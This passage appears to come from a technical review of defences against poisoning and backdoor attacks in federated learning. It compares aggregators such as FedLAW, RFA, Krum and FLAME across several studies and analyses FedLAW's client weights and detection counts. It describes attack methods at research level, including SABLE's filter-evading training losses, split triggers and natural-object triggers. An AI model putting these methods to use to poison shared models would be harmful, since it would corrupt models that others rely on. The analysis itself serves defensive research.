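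FedLAW has the highest accuracy in both columns, but its lead under the backdoor is tiny. RFA with *bucketing*, where the server first averages client updates in small groups, reaches 59.69%, a difference within the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100 with 10% or 20% attackers, plain RFA is slightly ahead of FedLAW.

FedLAW also had an advantage because it needs a limit on how many clients may receive any weight, and Parsa and colleagues set this to the true number of honest clients. They gave Krum and trimmed mean the attacker fraction too, whereas RFA and FedAvg don't use it. For a server that doesn't know how many clients are honest, they suggest starting with all clients and lowering the limit gradually.

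### Why the order of the defences changes

Under the inverse-gradient attack, a little leftover influence is enough to ruin the model. Suppose a rule gives every honest client the same weight and every attacker $\lambda$ times that weight. For each of the four classes that the attackers dominate, honest clients lower the loss on 1/15 of the images and attackers raise it on 14/15. The net weight on the class is then proportional to

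$$\frac{1}{15} - \frac{14}{15}\,\lambda,$$

which is negative once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/14. The model then unlearns the class, and training can diverge. RFA weights clients in inverse proportion to their distance from the result, so the attackers would have to lie at least 14 times as far away as the honest clients. They evidently don't, because RFA ended at exactly 10.00% in all five runs.

The median and trimmed mean limit how far attackers can push any one parameter. That prevents divergence, but accuracy still falls below 40%. Bulyan does well, presumably because its first stage excludes the reversed updates, which are far from most others.

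The backdoor attackers, by contrast, add a loss that the model can reduce without losing much accuracy on clean images, so any influence they keep after aggregation lowers accuracy only slightly. FedAvg gives them 40% of the total weight, yet its accuracy is still within four points of FedLAW's. Accuracy suffers more when an aggregator discards honest clients, as Krum and Bulyan do.

Aggregation rules that favour updates close to one another probably also let in attackers. Each backdoor attacker in these experiments trains on random labels, so attackers from the "cat" and "ship" groups both see all ten labels equally often. Honest clients from different groups see very different labels, so their updates point in different directions. The attackers' updates are therefore likely to be closer to one another than the honest ones are. Krum's 10.06% accuracy fits this explanation, since a model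 that learns only from random labels can do no better than guess. However, Krum also does badly under the inverse-gradient attack, so skewed data must account for part of its failure.

Bulyan's formal guarantee covers fewer than $(n-3)/4$ attackers, or at most 49 of 200 clients, and Parsa and colleagues point out that 80 is well outside it. Exceeding this limit can't fully explain Bulyan's low accuracy, because Bulyan also does worse than FedAvg with 40 attackers, reaching 54.52% on CIFAR-10 under the backdoor compared with FedAvg's 63.21%. With 80 attackers, bucketing raises Bulyan's accuracy from 18.62% to 48.04%, perhaps because averaging mixes attackers with honest clients and breaks up the attackers' cluster, but this is still worse than no defence.

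### A backdoor without a target

The backdoor accuracies are hard to interpret because the images stamped with the 8 × 8 black square have random labels, so the attack has no target label.

Measuring an attack success rate requires choosing a class, such as "ship", and counting how often the model gives that answer for stamped images. Here the rate would be about 10% whether the attack works perfectly or fails, because a perfect attack makes the model's answers random, and if the square has no effect, the model still answers "ship" for the tenth of test images that are ships. Accuracy on stamped images would be a more useful measure, since it falls towards 10% if the attack works and stays near its normal level if it doesn't.

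Parsa and colleagues report neither measure, only accuracy on ordinary images and the rate at which FedLAW identifies the malicious clients. The accuracies of 55.94% for FedAvg and 59.90% for FedLAW therefore do not show whether either model responds to the square.

It isn't clear that the black square can act as a trigger on MNIST. The digits are white on a black background, so the square erases any strokes in the middle of the image but leaves the hollow centre of a zero almost unchanged.

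If FedLAW gives every attacker zero weight, it keeps out any backdoor they carry, whether or not it has a fixed target. But these attackers use random labels, which keep their loss high and should make them easier to find than attackers with a fixed target. Parsa and colleagues also ignored the backdoor when tuning the defences. They chose each defence's settings by accuracy on held-out images, which can stay high whether or not a backdoor survives.

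### Success rates with a fixed target

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often backdoors with a fixed target succeed under a range of aggregators. Their CIFAR-10 runs use moderately mixed data and 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The server samples ten clients per round. The attackers stamp a 5 × 5-pixel patch on 20 of the 64 images in each training batch and relabel them as the target class.

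Dao and colleagues first train the model without attackers, for 2,000 rounds to an accuracy of 74.01% and then for 300 more with the defence switched on. The attack lasts the next 300 rounds, though in about a third of them the server happens to sample no attacker. Finally, the researchers run another 300 clean rounds to measure how long the backdoor survives. A second dataset, FEMNIST, contains handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, each of whom is a client.

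The table gives attack success (%) over the last 30 rounds of the attack, except in the final column. In the one-round attack, the malicious clients attack only once and scale up their updates. The edge-case attack uses rare inputs instead of a patch.

| Aggregator | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, patch, one round | FEMNIST, patch | FEMNIST, edge case | FEMNIST accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
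| FedAvg | 58.2 | 99.4 | 65.2 | 91.6 | 74.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5 | 49.8 | 26.4 | 88.5 | 54.1 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 23.3 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 68.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 | 85.6 | 93.0 | 70.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 | 0.2 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 93.8 | 73.3 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 27.9 |

When Parsa and colleagues measured accuracy under a backdoor attack, RFA was among the best defences and Krum had the lowest accuracy. Here, the patch succeeds 81.0% of the time under RFA, more often than under FedAvg, while Krum blocks it almost completely. The two studies differ in data, attacker share and model, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a backdoor is present.

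Dao and colleagues say the median and trimmed mean fail because the attackers' updates look much like honest ones, since less than a third of the attackers' training images carry the patch. That explains why these rules don't help, but not why trimmed mean and RFA do worse than FedAvg. Part of the reason may be that robust rules can amplify the attackers' influence where honest clients disagree, as the median did in the ten-client example.

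Some of the gap between FedAvg and the robust rules may also come from the server's step size rather than from how they combine updates. Dao and colleagues set the step size to 0.1 only for defences that have such a setting. In separate FedAvg runs, they found that a small step makes a backdoor grow more slowly and last longer. The main results show a similar contrast. Under FedAvg, the CIFAR-10 patch peaks at 70.5% and stays above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack ends. Under the median, it peaks at 90.9% and stays above 50% for only six rounds.

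The one-round attack reverses the ranking again. Scaling makes the malicious updates large, so trimmed mean and norm clipping, which shortens any update above a set length, stop the attack almost completely on CIFAR-10. Krum fails there, with a backdoor success rate of 75.8%. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the scaled updates being close to one another, though far from the honest ones, which leads Krum to pick one of them. On handwritten characters, however, Krum held the same attack to 0.6%.

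A low success rate can also mean that the defence has damaged the model. The robust learning rate, a rule by Ozdayi and colleagues, reverses the server's step on parameters where too few clients agree on the direction. It holds every attack in the table to a success rate of 11.3% or less, but it also cuts accuracy on FEMNIST to 27.9% with no attacker present. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate is erratic, and for the patch attack it reaches 100% at some point before ending at an average of 11.3%.

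Krum's robustness on FEMNIST depends heavily on the trigger, so a test with patches alone would overstate it. Krum blocks the patch almost completely, but the edge-case attack succeeds 96.5% of the time, slightly more often than under FedAvg.

Attackers can also compute the trigger to suit the current model. Dao and colleagues tested two such methods. A3FL optimises a small patch, while IBA trains a second network to generate the trigger. On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeded 100% of the time against every aggregator in the table except the robust learning rate, which limited it to 60.8%. Success was as high as 60% before the attackers had poisoned anything, because such triggers work partly as adversarial perturbations. An aggregator can't remove this effect by rejecting updates, so results for optimised triggers need to be compared with the success rate on a clean model.

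Some published attack results also depend on coding errors. Dao and colleagues found that most attack implementations add the trigger after normalising the image, although a real attacker could alter only the original image. They also found that A3FL's code allowed pixel values outside the possible range, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this.

### More attackers or a divided trigger

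A *distributed backdoor* splits the trigger among several malicious clients. Each client trains on its own piece, and the attacker later shows the finished model the whole trigger. The original paper reported that this attack is stronger and harder to detect than one in which a single client trains on the whole trigger. But four clients also send about four times as many malicious updates as one.

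Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, separated the two effects in 875 training runs. They compared one attacker using the full trigger, four attackers each using the full trigger, and four attackers using one piece each. The trigger is four thin bars near a corner of the image. As in Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the server samples ten of 100 clients per round, but with only four attackers, nearly two thirds of rounds include no attacker.

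Adding attackers raised the success rate in every run, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the dataset and model. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. Lian and colleagues also reproduced the original paper's one-off attack, in which four clients inject their pieces one after another. After 100 clean rounds, the success rate was 8.5 points higher with the split trigger than with a single attacker who injected once. It was 22.8 points higher with four attackers using the full trigger, and one attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of those four. So most of the split trigger's reported advantage comes from the number of malicious updates.

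Splitting the trigger changes what the model learns. The best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the whole trigger in models trained on pieces, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. None of the models required all four pieces. A defence that suppresses the whole trigger might therefore leave a working piece behind. Lian and colleagues checked 15 earlier papers and found that none had tested for this.

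The position of the bars also matters. On CIFAR-10, after 100 clean rounds, the split trigger did 9.6 points worse than the full one when the bars were close together, as in the original attack, but 16.6 points better when there was one bar in each corner of the image.

The corner version also survived attempts to repair the model. Lian and colleagues applied *Neural Cleanse*, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model give one particular answer, then trains the model to ignore it. Afterwards, the split corner trigger still worked 58.4% of the time and the full one 35.4%. Across all the models they repaired this way, the method lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Retraining the model on clean images, with or without pruning it first, left the backdoors in place.

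Lian and colleagues also tested four defences against the compact trigger on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum keeps several updates with the best Krum scores, while Krum keeps only one. FLAME groups similar updates, drops the outliers, clips the rest and adds noise.

| Defence | Success, full trigger (%) | Success, split trigger (%) | Malicious full-trigger updates admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
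| Clipping with noise | 71.5 | 60.7 | 100.0 |
| FLAME | 27.7 | 8.8 | 21.8 |
| FLTrust | 20.6 | 6.6 | 63.5 |

The split trigger is less effective than the full one under every defence, despite its reputation for stealth. FLTrust admits nearly two thirds of the malicious updates, three times as many as FLAME, yet the backdoor succeeds less often than under FLAME. FLTrust reduces an update's weight when its direction differs from that of the trusted reference, so an admitted update can still have little effect, which a count of admitted attackers does not measure.

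### Where the two benchmarks disagree

Dao and colleagues also found the split trigger weaker than the full one, by 37.8% to 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2% to 65.2% on FEMNIST. They attribute this to random sampling, because the pieces of the trigger reach the server in different rounds. The split trigger became stronger when they made all the attackers participate in the same rounds.

Random sampling can't be the full explanation, since Lian and colleagues also sampled clients at random, and in their CIFAR-10 runs the split trigger nearly matched the full one by the end of the attack. The split trigger did much worse only on small convolutional networks, where it trailed by up to 56.1 points when the attackers made two passes over their data per round. It caught up when the attackers could make up to six passes with either trigger. Dao and colleagues' FEMNIST model is also a small convolutional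 network, so their near-zero result may partly reflect too little local training.

Their results for FLAME are further apart. The full trigger succeeded 84.2% of the time in Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, where FLAME caught 11.5% of malicious updates, and 27.7% of the time in Lian and colleagues', where it caught 78.2%. Dao and colleagues used more attackers, and each poisoned 20 images per batch instead of five. Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attackers trained for six passes per round while honest clients trained for two, which may have made the malicious updates easier to spot. Neither study varied these settings under FLAME, so the cause of the gap remains unclear.

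Multi-Krum kept the full trigger's success rate low in both studies, at 12.2% in Dao and colleagues' runs and 9.4% in Lian and colleagues'. In Dao and colleagues' runs, though, the server was given the exact number of malicious updates in each round. Both studies also found that limiting the length of updates does not stop a sustained backdoor attack.

Implementation can affect defences as much as it affects attacks. In their first version, Lian and colleagues passed batch-normalisation statistics, the running averages a network keeps of its internal signals, through the defences as if they were ordinary parameters. This broke all the defended CIFAR-10 runs, which the team had to repeat.

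### Natural-looking triggers

An attacker in the physical world may prefer a trigger that attracts no attention, unlike the patches and bars that are convenient for experiments. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) describes SABLE, an attack whose trigger is a plausible part of the scene. In one test, the model classifies celebrities' hair colour, and the trigger is a pair of black sunglasses. In another, it classifies German traffic signs, and the trigger is a small blue cap above a stop sign.

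The malicious clients make their training images with MGIE, an image editor that follows written instructions such as "add black sunglasses to this person". The editor changes only the area around the eyes. Herath and colleagues discard edited images with visible flaws and test the backdoor on photographs that the attackers did not use to make triggers in training.

SABLE also changes how the attackers train. Each malicious client has some images in both clean and edited form, some only clean and some only edited. Its loss has four parts:

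- **Clean images:** the usual penalty for wrong answers.
- **Edited images:** a penalty for any answer other than the target.
- **Separation:** a term that pushes the network's internal responses to the clean and edited versions of one photograph apart.
- **Closeness:** a penalty for moving far from the shared model, which makes the update harder to filter.

The client also shrinks its changes to the parameters that matter most for clean images, which steers the backdoor towards directions where honest clients' loss is nearly flat.

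Herath and colleagues tested SABLE with about 10% to 20% malicious clients under FedAvg, trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FilterFL, a newer defence that tries to identify and exclude backdoor components during aggregation. They report high attack success under all five, and accuracy on clean images close to that of training without an attack. They conclude that tests with synthetic patches alone can overstate how robust a defence is.

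The baseline for SABLE is a simpler attack in the style of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which trains on a mix of clean and triggered images. SABLE did much better than this baseline under every aggregator tested. But the baseline lacks the separation and closeness terms and the protection of important parameters, so the comparison does not show how much of SABLE's success comes from the natural trigger. Measuring that would require running SABLE's training method with a patch. Dao and colleagues' FEMNIST results better support the conclusion about patches, since the same Krum server stopped 99.8% of patch attempts but only 3.5% of edge-case ones.

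Unlike edge-case inputs, sunglasses are common, so honest clients may well have photographs of people wearing them, labelled with the correct hair colour. Updates trained on these photographs would work against the backdoor. A server whose test set includes people in sunglasses could also notice that the model gets their hair colour wrong. It could never detect a secret pixel pattern this way, because the pattern would not appear in ordinary test images.

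## Recorded weights in an aggregator that learns them

FedLAW computes a weight for every client in each round and carries it over to the next. These weights are a more direct record of which clients shaped the model, and in which rounds, than the finished model's accuracy, which gives little indication of either. Parsa and colleagues plotted the weights for ten clients on MNIST. Clients that reversed their gradients lost their weight immediately, while backdoor clients lost theirs gradually. This is probably because of how FedLAW scores clients, though some details of the experiment do not fit the simplest explanation.

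### How FedLAW sets the weights

In FedLAW's notation, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $w$ for the aggregation weights and $f_i$ for the loss of client $i$. The method chooses $\theta$ and $w$ together to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i f_i(\theta).$$

Without further limits, this would give all the weight to the client with the lowest loss, such as a hospital with only routine scans, and none to a hospital with difficult cases. FedLAW therefore requires that the weights add up to 1, that none is negative, that at most $s$ clients get any weight, and that no client gets more than a cap $t$.

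All $n$ clients start with a weight of $1/n$. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The server sends the model $\theta_k$ to the clients. Each client trains on its own data and returns a gradient $g_i$, which is its total change to the parameters divided by $-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
2. The server combines the gradients using the current weights, which gives a trial model $\tilde\theta = \theta_k - \alpha\sum_i w_i g_i$.
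3. The server sends the trial model to the clients. They train again, starting from it, and return a second gradient $\tilde g_i$ and a loss $\tilde f_i$.
4. The server computes a score for each client.
5. It keeps the $s$ clients with the highest scores and sets every other client's weight to zero.
6. It turns the remaining scores into weights by shifting them all by the same amount and cutting off anything below zero or above $t$. It picks the shift that makes the weights add up to 1.
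7. It goes back to $\theta_k$ and applies the first set of gradients with the new weights.

The scores in step 4 are

$$h = w + \alpha\beta\, G^{\top}\tilde G w - \beta \tilde f,$$

where the columns of $G$ and $\tilde G$ are the clients' first and second gradients, and $\beta$ controls how fast the weights change. For a single client this is

$$h_i = w_i + \alpha\beta\,\Big\langle g_i,\ \sum_j w_j \tilde g_j\Big\rangle - \beta \tilde f_i.$$

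A client's score is its current weight, plus a term for how well its gradient aligns with all clients' second gradients, minus a term for its loss. Parsa and colleagues derive this formula by taking one gradient descent step on the weights, accounting for how the weights also determine the trial model.

Only differences between scores matter, because step 6 shifts every score by the same amount. If every client reports a loss of 2.3, the loss term has no effect.

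In step 7 the server discards the trial model and returns to $\theta_k$, so a client that drops out in step 5 has influenced only the trial model. An attacker that FedLAW excludes in the first round therefore never affects the model directly. This check requires a second exchange with every client, and the server has to store two gradients per client.

### What the two terms detect

The alignment term compares a client's gradient with the clients' combined update direction after the trial step. It is positive if the two broadly agree and negative if they conflict. The loss term measures how badly the model fits the client's training data.

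For small steps, FedLAW's objective is approximately

$$\sum_i w_i f_i(\theta_k) \;-\; \alpha\,\Big\|\sum_i w_i g_i\Big\|^2.$$

FedLAW therefore favours a group of clients with low losses and a long combined update. Opposing gradients cancel and shorten the combined update, which counts against a group that contains a reversing client.

In the earlier case of clients with identical data, 40% send $-g$ instead of $g$, so the average at equal weights is $0.2g$. If the second gradients are about the same as the first, the inner product is $+0.2\|g\|^2$ for an honest client and $-0.2\|g\|^2$ for an attacker. The attackers' weights fall, the average moves closer to $g$, and the gap between the scores widens in the next round. If the attackers ever held more than half the weight, the average would point along $-g$, the term would penalise honest clients, and the same feedback would raise the attackers'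 weights.

A reversing client that reports its loss truthfully should thus give itself away mainly through alignment, while poisoned data should affect both terms.

The two terms can differ greatly in size. The gradient a client sends is a sum over all its local training steps, roughly 250 in the ten-client runs, and the alignment term multiplies two such sums. The alignment term also equals $\beta/\alpha$ times the overlap between two changes in the parameters. At $\alpha = 0.01$, an overlap of 0.05 counts as much as 5 units of loss. Which term dominates depends on how far local training moves the parameters, which Parsa and colleagues do not report.

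### The ten-client traces

The weight traces come from a smaller experiment than the one with 200 clients that produced the accuracy results. Parsa and colleagues divided MNIST among ten clients at $q = 0.9$ and made four of them malicious. Each client trained a three-layer fully connected network for three passes over its data per round, in batches of 64 images. The charts show each client's weight over 100 rounds, starting at 0.1.

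With ten clients and ten label groups, a different digit presumably makes up 90% of each client's data. The four attackers then hold most of the data for four digits, as the 80 attackers did among 200 clients.

| Attack | How the attackers' weights fall |
|---|---|
| Inverse gradient | Immediately |
| Label flipping | Immediately |
| Backdoor | Gradually |
| Double attack | Gradually |

In the double attack, two of the four malicious clients reverse their gradients and the other two send noisy copies of the shared model's parameters. The two pairs start in different rounds, which may explain some of the delay. Honest clients' weights soon stabilize under all four attacks, and the attackers' weights eventually become negligible.

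This is weak evidence for a general difference in speed, since it comes from one easy dataset and ten clients. Parsa and colleagues show the weights only as curves, and they inferred the order of the two attacks from those curves. They give no measure of variation between runs and no table of how many rounds each attacker took to lose its weight, so it is unclear how many rounds "gradually" means.

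### A comparison that uses losses alone

Parsa and colleagues also built a version of FedLAW that ignores alignment, adapted from the general optimisation technique block successive upper-bound minimisation (BSUM). It computes the same trial model as FedLAW, then holds that model fixed and chooses the weights that minimise $\sum_i w_i \tilde f_i$, which gives the clients with the lowest losses as much weight as the cap allows. Like FedLAW, it then goes back and updates the model with the new weights.

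BSUM eventually suppressed the attackers under all four attacks, but FedLAW did so earlier. The difference in timing was largest for the inverse-gradient and double attacks, where FedLAW also learned faster and reached a higher final accuracy. Parsa and colleagues attribute BSUM's delay to the losses of clients that reverse their gradients, which stay close to those of honest clients.

BSUM probably catches these clients because the data are skewed. As the model unlearns the attackers' digits, it does badly on their clean data, so their truthfully reported losses rise above those of honest clients. If the data were spread evenly, this signal would be missing, and BSUM might never separate the two groups.

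The comparison supports the idea that alignment speeds up the detection of reversed gradients, but it does not isolate the effect, because BSUM and FedLAW also update weights differently. FedLAW adjusts each client's previous weight, while BSUM chooses the weights afresh from the latest losses, so a client's weight can go from zero to the cap in a single round. A cleaner test would remove only the alignment term from FedLAW's score.

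### Why the speeds may differ

The two terms may explain the traces, although Parsa and colleagues do not test this. A reversed gradient conflicts with honest gradients as early as the first round, but a poisoned dataset has an unusual loss only after the model has learned the real task.

An untrained ten-class model gives each answer a probability of about 0.1. Its loss is therefore $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ whatever the labels are, and a client with random labels looks normal. The losses diverge as the model improves. Suppose the model recognises every digit, with or without the black square, and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other nine answers:

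| Probability of the correct digit | Loss on correct labels | Loss on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (untrained) | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 2.76 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 4.15 |
| 0.991 | 0.01 | 6.22 |

The gap between the two clients grows from zero to more than six. Honest clients' losses fall, and the attackers' losses rise because a confident model is badly wrong on most random labels.

An example with invented numbers, using FedLAW's formula, shows what this could do to the weights. There are six honest clients and four attackers, $\beta = 0.01$, and the server can give weight to all ten clients if their scores allow it. In the inverse-gradient case, all honest gradients are equal, with $\alpha\|g\|^2 = 5$, and every client has the same loss. In the backdoor case, the attackers' gradients align as well as the honest ones, so only the loss distinguishes attackers from honest clients.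 The gap in loss is zero in the first round and grows by 0.5 per round up to 4.

| Rounds completed | Weight of each reversing client | Weight of each backdoor client |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.070 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

The reversing clients' weights fall to zero after five rounds and the backdoor clients' after nine. The delay gives the backdoor attackers more influence. Summed over all rounds, the four attackers' weights total 2.2 for the backdoor and 0.8 for the reversal, where 1 is equivalent to controlling the entire model for one round. Later honest training may overwrite what the model learned from the attackers, but the backdoor may remain even after their weights reach zero.

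### Immediate or gradual?

Parsa and colleagues give two accounts of how quickly FedLAW detects poisoned data. In Appendix C, they conclude from theoretical analysis that the scores of clients with poisoned data immediately fall below those of honest clients. In Appendix I.3, they describe traces in which the backdoor clients' weights fall gradually.

Both can be true, because the starting points differ. Appendix C considers a model trained on clean data and attacked only after a period when all clients were honest. Random labels would immediately cause a high loss in such a model. In the traces, the attack takes place early in training, before the model has learned the digits. If this is the reason, backdoor clients that start attacking later should lose their weight faster.

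Label flipping is harder to explain. The label-flipping clients lost their weight immediately, even though this attack is also data poisoning and an untrained model has a loss of 2.3 on flipped labels too. The loss term can't have lowered their weight in the first round, so the alignment term probably did. A client that labels every 1 as an 8 pushes the model consistently in a wrong direction. Random labels push an untrained model in all directions, and these pushes largely cancel, so the backdoor client's alignment would be close to zero. That may not be unusual when honest clients with different digits barely agree with one another.

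If that is right, the slow decline in the backdoor clients' weights is due as much to the random labels as to the backdoor. An attacker with a fixed target label would send a more consistent update, and the traces don't show how quickly FedLAW would reduce that attacker's weight.

### When clients measure their loss

Parsa and colleagues' paper is also unclear about which model the reported loss refers to. In the main text, clients report the trial model's loss, but in the pseudocode, each client first trains the trial model on its own data and then reports the loss of the resulting model.

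The difference matters from the first round. An honest client with 90% sevens can lower its loss to 0.54 by learning how common each digit is in its data. A client with random labels can get below 2.3 only by memorising individual images. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, backdoor clients could have stood out almost immediately, and the explanation based on an untrained model would not hold.

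Their weights could still have fallen gradually, because a small $\beta$ limits how much the loss can change a weight in one round. If the gap stayed at 1.76 and alignment did not also lower their weights, the attackers in the calculation above would lose all their weight in ten rounds at $\beta = 0.01$ and in about 950 at $\beta = 0.0001$. Parsa and colleagues tried values across this range in their main experiments but do not state which one they used for the traces.

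Measuring the loss after local training would also help an attacker with a fixed target. A client that gives every image the same label can bring its loss close to zero in a few local steps, well below the honest client's 0.54, so the loss term would favour it. Mixing in clean images would reduce this advantage, but the attacker could still report a normal loss.

### Reversal on skewed data

The argument that a reversed gradient conflicts with the honest ones from the start depends on honest clients largely agreeing, which they may not do at $q = 0.9$.

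The network's output layer has ten baseline values, one per digit, each raising or lowering its digit's score equally on all images. In an untrained model, a client whose images are 90% sevens has a gradient of −0.8 for the seven's baseline value and about +0.09 for each of the others. The server subtracts gradients, so this client's honest update raises the score for seven. Reversing the update would lower that score, but updates from the other honest clients, whose data contain few sevens, also lower it.

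With equal weights and four reversing clients, the inner product with the average gradient is 0.063 for an honest client and 0.095 for an attacker, so the alignment term favours the attackers on these ten parameters.

The recorded attackers still lost their weight immediately, so something must have outweighed this effect. Honest clients may agree more closely on the rest of the network, which has far more parameters. The loss term may also have contributed, because the trial step makes the attackers' digits less likely and so raises the loss on their clean data. The outweighed effect could still help explain why, with 200 clients on MNIST, FedLAW missed more reversing clients than backdoor clients.

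### Six places for ten clients

In their general settings, Parsa and colleagues set $s$ to the number of honest clients, which would be six here. An attacker can then keep its weight only by taking an honest client's place, so if all four attackers have some weight in a round, at most two honest clients can have any. During a gradual decline, FedLAW would therefore exclude honest clients while giving weight to attackers. With one digit per client, each exclusion would deprive the model of most of its examples of a digit.

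This is hard to reconcile with Parsa and colleagues' description of honest clients keeping stable, high weights. They may have used a larger $s$ for the traces, or started with $s = n$ and lowered it over time, which would by itself produce a gradual decline.

The cap $t$ is also unclear. The general setting is $t = 1/(s-10)$, which is negative for $s = 6$, so the ten-client runs must have used a different value. Six weights can add up to 1 only if $t$ is at least 1/6. If $t$ is 1/6, each of the six chosen clients gets a weight of 1/6 and the other four get 0. No client's weight could then decline smoothly, although the attackers' weights could fall to 0 one at a time.

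Such a tight cap would also make early mistakes hard to correct. An attacker that wins a place has a weight of 0.167, while the honest client it displaced has zero, and both weights carry over into the next scores. At $\beta = 0.01$, the honest client needs an advantage of 16.7 units of loss, or the equivalent in alignment, to regain its place. Random labels create a gap of only 6.2, even against a model that is 99.1% sure of the right digit. Smaller gaps do not add up over time because the attacker's weight returns to 0.167 after every round. Under a looser cap, the attacker's weight can fall gradually until the honest client can overtake it.

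An experiment that varied $\beta$ is consistent with this. Parsa and colleagues ran the label-flipping attack with 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, for twelve values of $\beta$ between 0.00001 and 0.01. Average accuracy on MNIST stayed between 82% and 88%. While all clients have the same weight, $\beta$ does not affect the order of their scores, so the first selection should be the same at any setting. However, a small $\beta$ makes a wrong selection harder to undo. The standard deviation between runs was below 3 points for the six largest values of $\beta$ and above 4 points for five of the six smallest. CIFAR-10 shows no such pattern, so the support is weak.

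The number of clients also affects the speed. With ten clients, a loss gap of 1 at $\beta = 0.01$ changes a score by a tenth of the starting weight. With 200 clients, the starting weight is only 0.005, so the same gap changes the score by twice the starting weight. A backdoor client that keeps its weight for several rounds among ten clients might therefore lose it in one round among 200. This matters in the larger experiments because the server stops updating the weights after 20 rounds, and any attacker that still has weight then keeps it.

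## Detection counts: which attackers end with no weight

In their experiments with 200 clients, Parsa and colleagues count how many attackers FedLAW leaves with practically no weight. They count a client as flagged if its weight is at most 0.0001, which is a fiftieth of every client's starting weight of 0.005.

*Recall* is the share of attackers that the server flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged clients that are attackers. If four of ten clients are malicious and the server flags three of them along with two honest clients, recall is 3/4 and precision is 3/5. Parsa and colleagues also report the share of all clients that the server classifies correctly, which is 7/10 in this example. When attackers are rare, this measure makes a detector look better than it is. With 20 attackers among 200 clients, a server that flags nobody scores 0.9.

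Each cell below gives precision, then recall, averaged over five runs.

| Skew $q$ | Attackers | MNIST, inverse gradient | MNIST, backdoor | CIFAR-10, inverse gradient | CIFAR-10, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.913 / 0.930 | 0.900 / 1.000 | 0.968 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 0.913 / 0.917 | 0.970 / 1.000 | 0.963 / 1.000 | 0.963 / 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 0.824 / 0.823 | 0.980 / 1.000 | 0.975 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
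| 0.6 | 80 | 0.880 / 0.874 | 0.979 / 1.000 | 0.956 / 0.973 | 0.968 / 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.707 / 0.857 | 0.915 / 1.000 | 0.901 / 0.990 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.825 / 0.825 | 0.959 / 1.000 | 0.943 / 0.985 | 0.968 / 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 0.833 / 0.833 | 0.988 / 1.000 | 0.969 / 0.997 | 0.972 / 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.899 / 0.904 | 0.997 / 1.000 | 0.997 / 0.997 | 0.966 / 1.000 |

FedLAW caught every backdoor client in all 16 settings. It missed about 13% of the reversing clients on MNIST and less than 1% on CIFAR-10. In the ten-client traces, which also used MNIST, reversing clients lost their weight sooner than backdoor clients did, but among 200 clients, FedLAW caught a smaller share of the reversing clients than of the backdoor clients.

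Detection varies widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With 20 reversing clients on MNIST at $q = 0.6$, the standard deviation of recall is 0.157. The reported means and standard deviations are consistent with four perfect runs and a fifth that missed seven attackers and excluded ten honest clients.

### A ranking with a quota

FedLAW's settings largely fix the number of flagged clients in advance. With 80 attackers, Parsa and colleagues set $s = 120$ and $t = 1/110$. At most 120 clients can hold weight, and at least 110 must, because no client may hold more than 1/110 of the total. So between 80 and 90 clients end with zero weight, regardless of the updates clients send.

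A zero weight is therefore a matter of rank. A client with perfectly good data gets one if enough other clients score higher, and an attacker escapes it if enough honest clients score lower. The same arithmetic applies to the other settings:

| Attackers | $s$ | $t$ | Clients that must get zero | Lowest precision at full recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 1/170 | 20 to 30 | 0.667 |
| 40 | 160 | 1/150 | 40 to 50 | 0.800 |
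| 60 | 140 | 1/130 | 60 to 70 | 0.857 |
| 80 | 120 | 1/110 | 80 to 90 | 0.889 |

Precision adds little to recall. Once FedLAW has caught all 80 attackers, it can exclude at most ten honest clients, so its precision is at least 0.889. Recall is more informative, since a server that excluded 80 clients at random would catch only 40% of the attackers, far fewer than FedLAW's ranking catches.

When precision equals recall, the server flagged exactly as many clients as there were attackers, so it flagged one honest client for each attacker it missed. With 60 reversing clients on MNIST at $q = 0.9$, about ten attackers kept some weight and about ten honest clients lost theirs. In six of the 64 results that Parsa and colleagues report across four attacks, precision is slightly higher than recall. This can't happen with the stated value of $s$, so some runs probably used a larger value.

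The quota also leaves the remaining clients with nearly equal weights. If 120 clients share the total weight under a cap of 1/110 each, fewer than 20 of them can hold less than half the cap. Parsa and colleagues credit FedLAW's robustness partly to how it reweights honest clients, but these settings allow little reweighting.

### Why reversing clients escape on MNIST

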